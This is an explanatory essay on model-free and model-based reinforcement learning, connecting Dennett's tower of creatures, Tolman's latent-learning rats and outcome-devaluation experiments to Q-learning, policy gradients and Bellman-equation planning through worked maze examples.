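# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning: from trial and error to foresight

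## What separates learning by trial and error from foresight?

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards and penalties which actions to take. The term refers to a problem that animals face, the branch of computer science that studies it formally, and the algorithms that solve it. A model-free algorithm chooses actions using stored values or a stored policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), without predicting what an action will lead to. A model-based algorithm represents what follows from each action and uses that to work out or improve its choices. Psychologists similarly distinguish animals' habits, which a situation triggers regardless of what their outcome is now worth, from goal-directed actions, which depend on knowledge of the outcome and on its current worth.

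*Kinds of Minds*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), describes the contrast in evolutionary terms, as floors of a tower. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, are born with fixed behavior that only natural selection improves, over generations. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat the ones that worked. This requires inborn reinforcers, signals that make an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. Creatures with these signals reversed would soon die out. Popperian creatures screen possible actions internally before performing any of them. The philosopher of science Karl Popper said this design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead."

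A Skinnerian creature has to make a mistake to learn from it, and some mistakes are fatal. A Popperian creature's first move is better than chance if its inner filter carries accurate information about the world. Dennett compares the filter to a flight simulator, where pilots find out which maneuvers fail without losing a plane. He warns against taking the comparison too literally, since the filter need not be a replica of the world. Pilots who had only read a book about possible emergencies would still do far better than pilots who had to discover everything in the air.

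### The inner environment

Dennett had laid out the reasoning behind the tower earlier, in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", a 1975 paper reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981). The paper starts from the constraint that a psychological explanation of intelligence must not assume intelligence, for instance by putting a clever little man at the controls. Natural selection explains bodies and instincts without assuming intelligence. The law of effect, roughly the principle that rewarded behavior recurs, does the same for learning. A creature produces responses more or less arbitrarily, and reinforcers mechanically preserve the useful ones. But the behaviorists' version of the law could not explain success without practice. People, and even monkeys, often think out a good course of action that they have never tried. Brain wiring that has never driven behavior has had no effects on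 the world, so the world cannot have reinforced it.

Dennett's solution was to give the creature a second environment inside it, which he defined minimally as an input-output box that provides feedback for events in the brain. Suppose that mutations produce such boxes at random among Skinnerian creatures. Some boxes will favor harmful behavior, others will make no difference, and a few will happen to favor mostly behavior that would succeed outside. Creatures with boxes of this last kind learn faster and more safely, so they spread. This account doesn't presuppose intelligence, and the box doesn't have to be entirely innate, because conditioning could improve it. On this view, foresight is still generate-and-test, in which one process proposes candidates and another accepts or rejects them, but the testing happens inside the creature.

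He went further and argued that all genuine learning has this form. When a system learns, it redesigns itself, and the information that determines the new design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system was built to change in that way at that time. In every other case, some of the contributions to the new design are arbitrary, whether they come from inside or outside the system. Learning therefore requires a generator to supply these contributions and a tester that uses information already in the old design to reject bad ones, because without that test the result would be no better than chance.

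Dennett called this argument intuitive and sketchy. Its conclusion is only that every learning process includes generate-and-test at some level, without specifying which. For example, selection in the distant past could have given an animal the ability to plan, even if the animal doesn't plan by producing options and testing them one at a time.

### Thorndike's law and Tolman's rats

Psychologists had by then argued over the law of effect for more than half a century. As Edward Thorndike stated it in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), an animal's responses to a situation become more firmly connected with that situation, other things being equal, when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows them. Those responses are then more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. To keep the law from being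 circular, Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behavior, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. The satisfaction also had to come soon after the response. Thorndike wrote that a cat that gets out of its box one second after turning a button will soon form the habit, but will almost certainly never do so if the door takes five hundred seconds to open.

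Thorndike thought that the law of effect, together with a law of exercise under which repetition alone also strengthens a connection, explained all learning. He explicitly rejected the idea that thinking of an act's result could by itself produce the act. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains the theory, reward only strengthens a bond between situation and response. The animal does not associate the response with the reward or learn to expect anything.

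Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats come to expect things. According to the usual account, which *Re-charting Tolman's cognitive maps* sets out, he broke with behaviorism in 1948 because it could not explain certain experiments, and he proposed that rats have "cognitive maps", representations of the layout of familiar places. In the best known of these experiments, from 1930, Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped units once a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the third found none for ten days and then found food on every run from day 11.

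The rats improved only a little without food, but the late-rewarded group improved abruptly after a single rewarded run. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure drawn from the data, shows these rats doing as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food from the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the animals had learned the layout without reward but had not used what they knew until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. It is why they separate what an animal has learned from what it does, a distinction that Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* traces to this experiment.

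Behaviorists replied that exploration might satisfy a curiosity drive, in which case the rats would have been earning a reward all along. Dennett considers this an empty defense of the theory, because any place with something to learn in it would then count as rewarding. But he grants that something like curiosity must drive any powerful learner.

An experiment by Spence and Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, is harder to explain away. They used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For seven days, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran to each side equally often, and were simply returned to the living cage afterward. Then the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty ones mostly went right, so they had learned where the food and water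 were. Any reward from satisfying curiosity or returning home cannot explain the difference, because it would have strengthened both turns equally.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Both sides of this dispute can state their case in terms from computer science. Julia Haas defines most of them in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. An agent is whatever learns and decides. Its environment is everything it interacts with but cannot change at will, often including parts of its own body. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is any decision it has to learn how to make. Reward is a number that measures how desirable a state, or an action in a state, is in itself. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action.

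The value of a state, or of an action taken in a state, is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it follows a given policy. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans is not rewarding, but it has high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding. A learner can store such a value as a single number, called a cached value, without any record of the outcome that produced it. An agent can learn without a world model, which is a representation, learned or given, of what follows from each action in each state.

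For Thorndike's cat, the box is the state, turning the button is an action, and getting out to food is the reward. Learning changes the cat's policy but adds no world model. Tolman's rats acquired a world model first and used it once there was food to reach. C. R. Gallistel's *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* presents the dispute in similar terms. Either the consequences of past behavior change an animal's policy, as the law of effect assumes, or they only supply information to a fixed policy. When the world changes abruptly, an animal that finds its policy by trial and error has to adjust slowly. An animal that applies a fixed policy to new information can adjust as abruptly as the world does, as the late-rewarded rats did after one meal.

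The proposed mapping treats Skinnerian creatures as model-free learners and Popperian creatures as model-based ones. Different papers supply different parts of it. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* (2019), a paper on artificial and biological spiking networks, identifies agents that only react with Dennett's Skinnerians, and agents that act on predictions with his Popperians. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) pairs model-free learning with habitual behavior and model-based learning with deliberation. It also reports that artificial model-based agents have matched model-free ones with orders of magnitude fewer samples of experience, an advantage much like the one Dennett claimed for his lucky mutants.

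The inner environment has a close engineering counterpart in Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). In Dyna, a single process operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The mapping is a good first approximation, but each side of it contains more than one thing.

### What the mapping leaves out

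The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks that Dennett's tower lacks a floor near the bottom and stops being a tower higher up. The missing floor is classical conditioning, through which Pavlov's dogs came to treat a bell as a sign of food. Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can learn this way Humean creatures, after David Hume's account of how ideas become linked. They learn correlations between events they perceive, and could do so even if they could not tell good outcomes from bad ones. A purely Humean animal might learn that food follows the press of a lever, but this would give it no reason to press the lever itself, so it would have to wait for the lever to go down.

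In nature, too, some animals seem to learn by classical conditioning but not from the consequences of their actions. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can be classically conditioned, but the surveys that Godfrey-Smith uses do not report that it learns from consequences. He does discuss a borderline case in which it avoids food that has made it sick. Taken at face value, a 2013 review of invertebrate learning implies that all Skinnerian animals are also Humean, but that many Humean animals are not Skinnerian. He is cautious about this because the lack of a report is weak evidence that an animal lacks the ability.

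If he is right, evolution produced a simple kind of prediction before it produced learning from reward, so prediction alone cannot separate Popperian creatures from the rest. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* classes agents that act in anticipation of a stimulus as Popperian, but classical conditioning already allows for that. A Popperian creature has to predict the result of an action it has not yet taken.

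Godfrey-Smith also denies that classical conditioning is a generate-and-test process, because the animal learns directly from events in the world instead of producing candidates for those events to eliminate. Dennett's general argument could perhaps cover conditioning, since he allows that a system may select among the stimuli that happen to reach it. But "generate-and-test" would then be too broad to distinguish creatures that try out actions from those that don't.

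Godfrey-Smith describes several abilities beyond Skinnerian trial and error, rather than a single next step, and an animal may have more than one of them. Honeybees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new sizes. Stingrays and red-footed tortoises can imitate. Rats and bees map their surroundings. Some creatures can also reason about causes. After watching the wind shake fruit from a branch, they realize that they could shake the branch themselves. In an experiment, two-year-old children saw the shortcut in a puzzle box that posed this sort of problem, but New Caledonian crows did not. Popperian foresight may build on one or several of these abilities. "Model-based" covers all of them, so a creature with that label could have a good map of its surroundings but a poor grasp of causes.

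The two philosophers also disagree about how much foresight an animal needs to count as Popperian. Dennett includes mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates, because they use information to presort their options before acting. One of his examples is a rat that eats a new food, vomits because of an injected drug, and afterwards avoids anything that smells or tastes like that food. Godfrey-Smith replies that if any such filter is enough, then classical conditioning is enough. He argues that a real Popperian needs an internal way to work out what would happen if it did a particular thing. People have this ability, but he thinks it is unclear whether any other animal does, with some mammals and birds as possibilities.

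Godfrey-Smith has the stronger argument, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning helps to show why. A bad feeling that has become attached to a taste works much like a cached value, an evaluation of the food that the rat can act on without predicting what eating it would lead to. So one of Dennett's own examples of a Popperian filter may be model-free. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, later conceded much of this. He called his creatures "cartoons or caricatures" of real minds, accepted that there are creatures in between, and described the rat's aversion as a simple substitute for a model that involves more comprehension.

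Tolman's rats are also not clearly Popperian. Latent learning is good evidence that they had a world model, but it does not show that they tried out routes in that model before running.

### Three questions about an agent

The mapping conflates how an agent learned, how it computes a choice, and what it wants. Dennett's pilots show why these need to be distinguished. They learn in a simulator, practicing on a model of the world at no risk to themselves, but they may not use a model in the cockpit. After enough drill, an alarm may trigger the right movement before the pilot has predicted anything, so that training in a model has produced a model-free choice. Conversely, a chess player who has learned only from real games may still think several moves ahead.

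We can't tell from either fact what the pilot wants, which could be to land safely or to satisfy an examiner. Reinforcement learning can make it seem that we can tell from the training. In the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto propose that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of reward. If they are right, anyone who knows an agent's reward knows its goal.

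But as Haas points out, a researcher designs a machine's reward to convey what the agent should achieve, whereas an animal has no one outside it to award points. The animal must somehow assign reward to what it senses, and there is no agreed account of how. A reward that has shaped an action also need not be what the agent now acts for. If Thorndike was right about his cat, food trained it to turn the button, but it turns the button without expecting food. The standard test of whether an animal is acting for the food is to make the food worthless to it and see whether the action declines.

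## How do the two kinds of learner choose an action?

Whether an animal keeps working for food it no longer values depends on how it computes its choices. *A normative perspective on motivation*, by Niv, Joel and Dayan, uses a small maze to show why. A rat at the start can turn left or right. Left leads to a junction with cheese in one arm and nothing in the other. Right leads to a junction with water in one arm and carrots in the other. To a hungry rat, the cheese is worth 4, the carrots 3, the water 2 and the empty arm 0.

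The first choice is the hard one because neither turn brings any reward by itself. The rat has to judge each turn by what it can get one turn later. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. When a result comes only at the end of a series of actions, the learner has to work out how much each action contributed.

### Learning from prediction errors

A model-free learner can handle the maze with six cached values, one for each turn at each of the three places where it has to choose. All six start at 0. In Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the learner revises one of them after every turn:

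Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, and Q(s, a) is the cached value of that action in that state. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. The immediate reward is r, and s′ is the state the learner reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest cached value among the actions a′ available in s′, or 0 if the run is over. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, cheese worth 4 at the junction would be worth 3.6 at the start. The examples below set γ to 1, which means no discounting. The learning rate α, here 0.5, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time.

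The expression in square brackets is the prediction error: the reward just received, plus the best value now available, minus the value the learner expected. The cached value rises when the error is positive, meaning things turned out better than expected, and falls when it is negative.

Suppose the rat goes left and takes the cheese several times in a row. On the first run, the left turn brings no reward and leads to a junction where both values are still 0, so the error is 0 and the value of left stays at 0. The cheese then produces an error of 4, which raises the value of the cheese turn to 2. On the second run, the left turn leads to a junction whose best value is now 2, so the error is 2 and the value of left rises to 1.

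| Run | Error at the left turn | New value of left | Error at the cheese | New value of the cheese turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 3.96 | 0.01 | 4.00 |

Once the rat has also explored the right side often enough, the values at the start settle at 4 for left and 3 for right. The rat then only has to compare these two numbers to choose a side.

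A rat that picks arms at random gets 2 on average after going left and 2.5 after going right, so right is the better turn under its current behavior. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, judges actions this way because it uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next. Sarsa comes to favor left only as the rat stops choosing at random. Because of the "max" in its rule, Q-learning values left by its best continuation, however often the rat enters the empty arm.

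Both algorithms are forms of temporal-difference learning, in which a learner uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one instead of waiting for the final result. Haas explains this with a weather forecast. If a forecaster on Monday predicts a 90% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday predicts 60%, the forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

Older theories of conditioning lacked this step. In *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, Niv (2009) traces the idea back to the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in which animals learn only when events surprise them. That model predicted only the reward about to arrive. A rat that learned this way would come to value the turn toward the cheese, but its value for the left turn at the start would stay at 0. Temporal-difference learning also eases the problem of delay that Thorndike had noticed with his cats. The food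 may come much later, but when the learner reaches the junction, it can use the value already cached there to correct its earlier prediction.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the cached values converge, with probability 1, to the values of the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps its values in a table, that rewards are bounded, and that the learner never stops trying every action in every state. The learning rates for each action must also shrink, but slowly enough that they add up to infinity, so that the learner can undo any early mistake, and quickly enough that their squares add up to a finite number, so that random fluctuations die out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions. Nothing in the maze is random, so a constant rate of 0.5 also works there. Sutton called the proof a landmark in his introduction to the journal issue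 in which it appeared.

Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table, so programmers have a neural network estimate the values instead. The proof that Q-learning converges does not cover that case, but the method often works anyway. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) note in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the deep Q-network, which played Atari video games at a superhuman level, was based on a variant of Q-learning.

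### Storing a policy instead of values

A model-free learner can also choose actions without estimating their values. Policy-gradient methods store the policy itself as a set of adjustable numbers and change them after each outcome to make well-rewarded actions more probable. Ronald Williams presented a gradient theory of this kind in the same journal issue, for tasks in which reward is immediate.

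Suppose the rat is equally likely to go left or right at the start and always makes the best turn after that. With a typical version of the rule and a small step size, going left and finding cheese might raise the probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.55, and going right and finding carrots might lower it to 0.46. Cheese changes the probability more than carrots do, so over many runs the rat learns to go left almost every time.

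Actor-critic methods combine a stored policy with stored values. The critic learns how good each state is, and its prediction errors train the actor, which is the policy.

### The dopamine evidence

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal a prediction error. As Haas recounts, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague found in a 1997 paper that the temporal-difference rule closely describes the recorded firing of these neurons. The neurons respond to an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, and their firing drops if the reward doesn't come. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, treat this shift from the reward to its predictor as a hallmark of caching.

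The table above shows the same kind of shift. On the first run, the whole error occurs at the cheese, and by the third run, the larger error occurs at the left turn. If a fully trained rat found the cheese missing, its error would be 0 − 4 = −4, which corresponds to the drop in firing.

This is good evidence that brains learn from prediction errors, but it does not settle which rule they use. Niv (2009) compared recordings from monkeys and rats in *The Neuroscience of Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, to see whether dopamine fits Sarsa or Q-learning. The two studies supported different rules, and she left the question open.

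### Planning with a learned model

A model-based learner keeps a record of where its turns lead and, separately, of what it finds there. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the learning as keeping track of the sequence of states and of the reward available in each one. The simplest way to do this is to count:

P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times it ended up in s′. Dividing the second count by the first gives P(s′ | s, a), which estimates the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. If ten left turns have all led to the cheese junction, the estimate is 1. If a faulty door had sent the rat to the other junction on one of the ten, the estimates would be 0.9 for the cheese junction and 0.1 for the other. The learner also averages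 the rewards it has received on reaching each state to get the reward model, R(s′). In the maze, each kind of food counts as a state, so R(cheese) is 4.

Ten or fewer visits provide little evidence, so the simulated planner of Daw and colleagues starts with every transition equally likely and tracks how uncertain its estimates are. Adding one imaginary visit to each possible destination has a roughly similar effect. With two destinations, a single left turn that led to the cheese junction would then give an estimated probability of 2/3, and fifty such turns would give 51/52, or about 0.98.

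A model-based learner can count transitions without any reward, so it could have used the ten days that Tolman's late-rewarded rats spent in their maze without food. A Q-learner would have learned nothing in those ten days, because with no reward and all values at 0, every prediction error is 0. Even after food appeared, each run would have carried its value back by only one choice. In a maze of fourteen units, the first choice would have changed only after fourteen rewarded runs, whereas the rats improved abruptly after one. This counts against the simplest form of caching, but not against all model-free learning, because some algorithms spread credit over all the recent actions.

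To choose, the planner uses the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which the values of the best policy must satisfy:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sign Σ means that the learner works out the bracket for every state s′ that the action might lead to, weights each result by its probability, and adds them up. In the maze all the probabilities are 1, and the easiest way to do the search by hand is to start from the food:

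- At the left junction, the cheese arm is worth 4 and the empty arm 0, so the best value is 4.
- At the right junction, the water is worth 2 and the carrots 3, so the best value is 3.
- At the start, turning left is worth 0 + 4 = 4, and turning right is worth 0 + 3 = 3.

The rat goes left. With the faulty door, left would be worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9. Calculating this at the moment of choice is called decision-time planning. A learner can also do the calculation between choices and store the results, as Dyna does.

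The planner has arrived at the same values as the Q-learner, 4 and 3, and the Bellman equation shows why. As Niv explains, the two sides of the equation agree only when the values are correct, and the gap between them is a prediction error. Calculating that gap exactly requires a world model. A model-free learner instead estimates it from the single reward and next state it has just observed, and over many visits these samples occur in proportion to their true probabilities. The two learners can therefore end up behaving identically in a world that stays the same.

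The two learners differ in how much experience they need. A planner learns the whole maze in four runs, one to each arm. Suppose a Q-learner makes the same four runs in the order cheese, empty arm, water, carrots. Its values are then 1 for left and 0.5 for right, so it prefers left. If it instead visits the empty arm before the cheese and the carrots before the water, its values are 0 for left and 0.75 for right, so it prefers right. The planner's values are the same in either order.

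Watkins and Dayan warn, however, that choosing as if the current model were accurate leads to poor results early in learning. If a planning rat's first two runs end in the empty arm and at the carrots, and it assumes that untried arms hold nothing, it will go right every time and never find the cheese. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest value can get stuck in the same way. Both need to explore, for instance by choosing at random on a small share of their turns.

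### When the cheese becomes worthless

Suppose the trained rat learns, outside the maze, that cheese is now worthless to it. For the planner, this changes one entry in the reward model, R(cheese), from 4 to 0. The next time the rat is at the start, it repeats its earlier calculation. The best value at the left junction is now 0, so left is worth 0 and right is still worth 3. The rat goes right immediately, without having to try left again first.

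The cached learner has no entry for cheese, only for turns. Its values at the start are still 4 and 3, so it goes left:

- On the first visit, the left turn leads to a junction where the best cached value is still 4. The prediction error is 0 + 4 − 4 = 0, so the value of left stays at 4. Only then does the rat reach the cheese, get nothing from it, and lower the value of the cheese turn from 4 to 2.
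- On the second visit, the error at the left turn is 0 + 2 − 4 = −2, and the value of left falls to 3. The value of the cheese turn falls to 1.
- Left and right are now tied. If the rat goes left a third time, the error is 0 + 1 − 3 = −2, and the value of left falls to 2. From then on it goes right.

Drummond and Niv point out that this inflexibility comes from storing only a total, not from one particular algorithm. The learner cannot take out the part that has changed, so it has to experience the consequences again. In their example, someone hears that the road home is blocked. A planner can use the news immediately, whereas cached values stay the same until the person has driven into the obstruction. Drummond and Niv also describe people who have moved house and, while talking to a friend, turn toward their old address.

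A change in the animal's needs has the same effect as a change in the food. If the rat is thirsty instead of hungry and water is now worth 5, a planner turns right, toward the water, much as Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats went to the side where they had seen water. Cached values learned when the rat was hungry still favor left. Niv and colleagues suggest that habits can steer an animal properly only in the states of need in which it learned them. In a new state, they propose, a need can still energize the habit in a general way, so a thirsty rat might run faster but still head toward the cheese.

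Storing a policy instead of values does not help. In the simplest policy-gradient rule, the size of each change is proportional to the reward, so a reward of 0 changes nothing. The rat would start to favor right only after it had occasionally turned that way and found carrots. Actor-critic methods avoid this by comparing the reward with the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 4 and the rat gets nothing, the turn toward the cheese becomes less likely, but the rat still has to go there first.

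The planner can also be slow to adapt, because its speed depends on how its world model changes as well as on planning. Suppose the rat has found good cheese twenty times, averages all its experience, and can learn that the cheese has lost its value only by tasting it in the maze. After one bad piece, its estimate of the cheese is 80/21, or about 3.8, and it needs seven bad pieces to bring the estimate below 3, which is slower than the Q-learner. The simulated learners of Daw and colleagues give old observations less and less weight, which lets them adapt faster. But the planner in the example above was quick because a single event could rewrite the entry for cheese, and the value of every route to the cheese depends on that entry.

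### What each method costs

Caching lets the learner choose with little computation. At the start of the maze it compares two numbers, and it would still compare only two if the food were twenty turns away. However, the cached values adjust slowly. Two or three visits are enough with a learning rate of 0.5, but with a rate of 0.1, the value of left takes ten disappointing visits to fall below 3. Distance adds to the delay. If the cheese were ten turns from the start, the first nine visits would not change the value of the first turn at all. A higher learning rate would speed up the adjustment, but when rewards vary by chance, it would also make the values swing with each lucky or unlucky result.

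Planning has the opposite trade-offs. In a maze where every junction offers two turns, a full search compares 4 endings at a depth of two turns, 1,024 at ten and 1,048,576 at twenty. A planner that checked a thousand endings a second would need about one second for ten turns and more than seventeen minutes for twenty. If many routes pass through the same places, the planner can save work by evaluating each place only once, but there may still be too many places. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and going through them once at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. Yet Sutton reports that a program by Gerald Tesauro, which learned to evaluate positions by temporal differences, played as well as expert humans in 1992.

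Large problems also require more work from a learner that caches values, but most of that work happens before the moment of choice. In the maze with twenty turns, a table would need about two million values, and the rat would have to visit a place repeatedly before its values there were useful.

The other drawback of planning is error. A planner chains predictions together, so mistakes in its model accumulate. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a two-step forecast is entirely right about 90% of the time, a ten-step forecast 60%, and a twenty-step forecast 36%. The values may be less affected, because a wrong path can be worth about as much as the right one. Watkins and Dayan use a bound on this effect in their proof. If two worlds have nearly the same transitions and rewards, the difference in the value of a sequence of actions grows at most with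 the square of its length. Doubling the depth of a search can therefore roughly quadruple the error, but an accurate enough model still gives accurate values.

Planners also make errors when they take shortcuts to save time. One shortcut is pruning, or dropping branches that look bad early on. As Drummond and Niv note, a chess player who prunes this way may miss a queen sacrifice that wins the game. Daw and colleagues represent such inaccuracies as noise that grows with every step of the search. They assume this noise rather than measure it, but some inaccuracy is hard to avoid when there is no time for a full search. A learner with cached values avoids this problem because it only has to look them up, although the values may be out of date.

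Another shortcut is to search a few steps ahead and use cached values for everything beyond. Drummond and Niv compare this to expert chess players, who in the middle of a game rarely look many moves ahead and rely on their sense of which positions are good. The program MuZero also combines search with learned values. In the maze, a rat that plans this way might use its model only to predict which junction each turn leads to, and then look up the best cached value there. Although this rat plans with a world model, its search stops one turn short of the cheese. When the cheese becomes worthless, the cached value is still 4, so the rat goes left. It needs one disappointing visit, rather than two or three, before it changes its mind.

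## How can one tell whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome?

Psychologists run the cheese experiment on real animals, usually with a lever instead of a maze, and call it outcome devaluation. The animal first learns to press the lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food worthless to the animal. When the lever returns, pressing it produces nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses. An animal that presses for the sake of the food should now press less.

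Several early attempts with rats found no such drop, but Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found one in 1981. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the experiment in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. When the experimenters returned the lever but delivered no pellets, the rats that had come to refuse the kind they had worked for pressed less than the others.

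The free pellets make the result convincing. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a familiar food, so neither the illness nor the dislike can explain the difference. The rats differed in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked, so they must have known which food the lever produced.

Experimenters can also let an animal eat its fill of the food just before the test, as Bouton (2021) notes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, and compare it with animals that have filled up on something else. Satiety wears off, so the same animal can take the test twice, once after each food. Experimenters have to change a rat's reward through its body because they can't rewrite it directly, as a programmer could for an artificial agent.

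### Why the test has to be unrewarded

If the lever still delivered sickening pellets, a rat that knew nothing about outcomes would also stop pressing, just as the Q-learner in the maze eventually stopped going to the cheese. The experimenter therefore has to measure pressing before the rat finds out what pressing now brings. Pressing without reward also lowers cached values, but it does so in both groups, so the evidence is the difference in pressing between them.

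*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment that shows how a rewarded test can mislead. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, to get sugar water. Right after the session, eight of them received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. In the next day's unrewarded test, the two groups performed the earlier action in the sequence about equally often. But when sugar water later became available again, the first group soon cut back on that action too. A rewarded session alone would have suggested that this action depended on what the rats knew about the drink.

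### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed a lever less once the pellets had become sickening, but rats that had earned 500 had formed a habit and pressed about as often as rats whose pellets were still good.

The rule that links presses to food matters as well. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so an animal that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it, much as a flower has to refill with nectar between visits. Perez and Dickinson give these formulas for the two schedules:

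Ratio: Y = nB

Interval: Y = B / (tB + a)

Y is the number of rewards per minute and B is the number of presses per minute. The chance that a press produces a reward is n, the average interval in minutes is t, and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose n is 1/30, t is half a minute and a is 1. If a rat slows from 60 presses a minute to 30, its reward rate falls from 2 pellets a minute to 1 on the ratio schedule, but only from 1.94 to 1.88 on the interval schedule.

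The failed attempts before 1981 had all used interval schedules. To test whether the schedule was the reason, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) trained rats on an interval schedule and paired each with a rat on a ratio schedule whose presses were equally likely to produce a pellet. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group. The result was the same when the experimenters matched the groups on pellets per minute instead. In this comparison, the interval rats pressed more slowly, so each of their presses was more likely to produce a pellet.

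Both learners in the maze estimate how much reward an action brings, and neither estimate explains this result. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences that doing more of it brings more reward. An interval schedule mostly hides this relation. Long training also hides it, because an animal that always presses at the same steady rate never finds out what happens when it slows down. A later experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson fits this idea. Rats that could choose between two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule, remained sensitive to devaluation, while rats with the same training on a single lever did not.

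Rats in Bouton's laboratory were unusually resistant to forming a habit when pressing a lever could produce pellets only during a 30-second tone. They pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and much less at other times. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the pellets became sickening. When a lever can produce pellets throughout the session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

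Half of the tones had passed without a pellet. When Bouton and his colleagues made every tone bring at least one, a habit did form, even though the total number of rewards was the same. In both cases pressing paid off only during the tone, so the rats could still experience that pressing brought food. Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward for it becomes predictable.

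### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A companion test, contingency degradation, keeps the value of the food the same but makes the action unnecessary. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical procedure, in which an animal learns to press a lever for a pellet and then starts to receive pellets whether or not it presses. Animals respond by pressing less.

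This drop doesn't require a world model. If food arrives while a Q-learner is waiting, the cached value of waiting rises and pressing loses its advantage. Experimenters can control for this by using two rewards. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions, each producing a different juice. They were also given free juice, which was the same as the juice they were working for in some sessions and different in others. If a Q-learner likes both juices equally, either kind of free juice makes waiting equally attractive. But only free juice of the same kind makes the action pointless as a way to get that juice. The marmosets worked less when the two juices matched.

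### Belief and desire

The two tests correspond to two criteria that Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990. They argued that an animal's action should be explained by mental states only if there is evidence that the animal believes the action causes an outcome and desires that outcome, and that this belief and desire combine rationally to produce the action. Contingency degradation changes what the animal should believe, and devaluation changes what it should desire. Researchers can run both tests on the same animals, as in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, where each test ended in an unrewarded choice between two actions.

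An animal can meet one criterion without the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats that had received MK-801, a drug that interferes with memory, still responded less for a devalued reward but seemed less sensitive to changes in whether their actions produced it. Classical conditioning could explain this. An animal approaches a place or signal that it associates with food, and does so less when the food loses its value, even if it doesn't know what its actions cause. So passing the devaluation test doesn't necessarily show that an animal has the belief that Heyes and Dickinson require.

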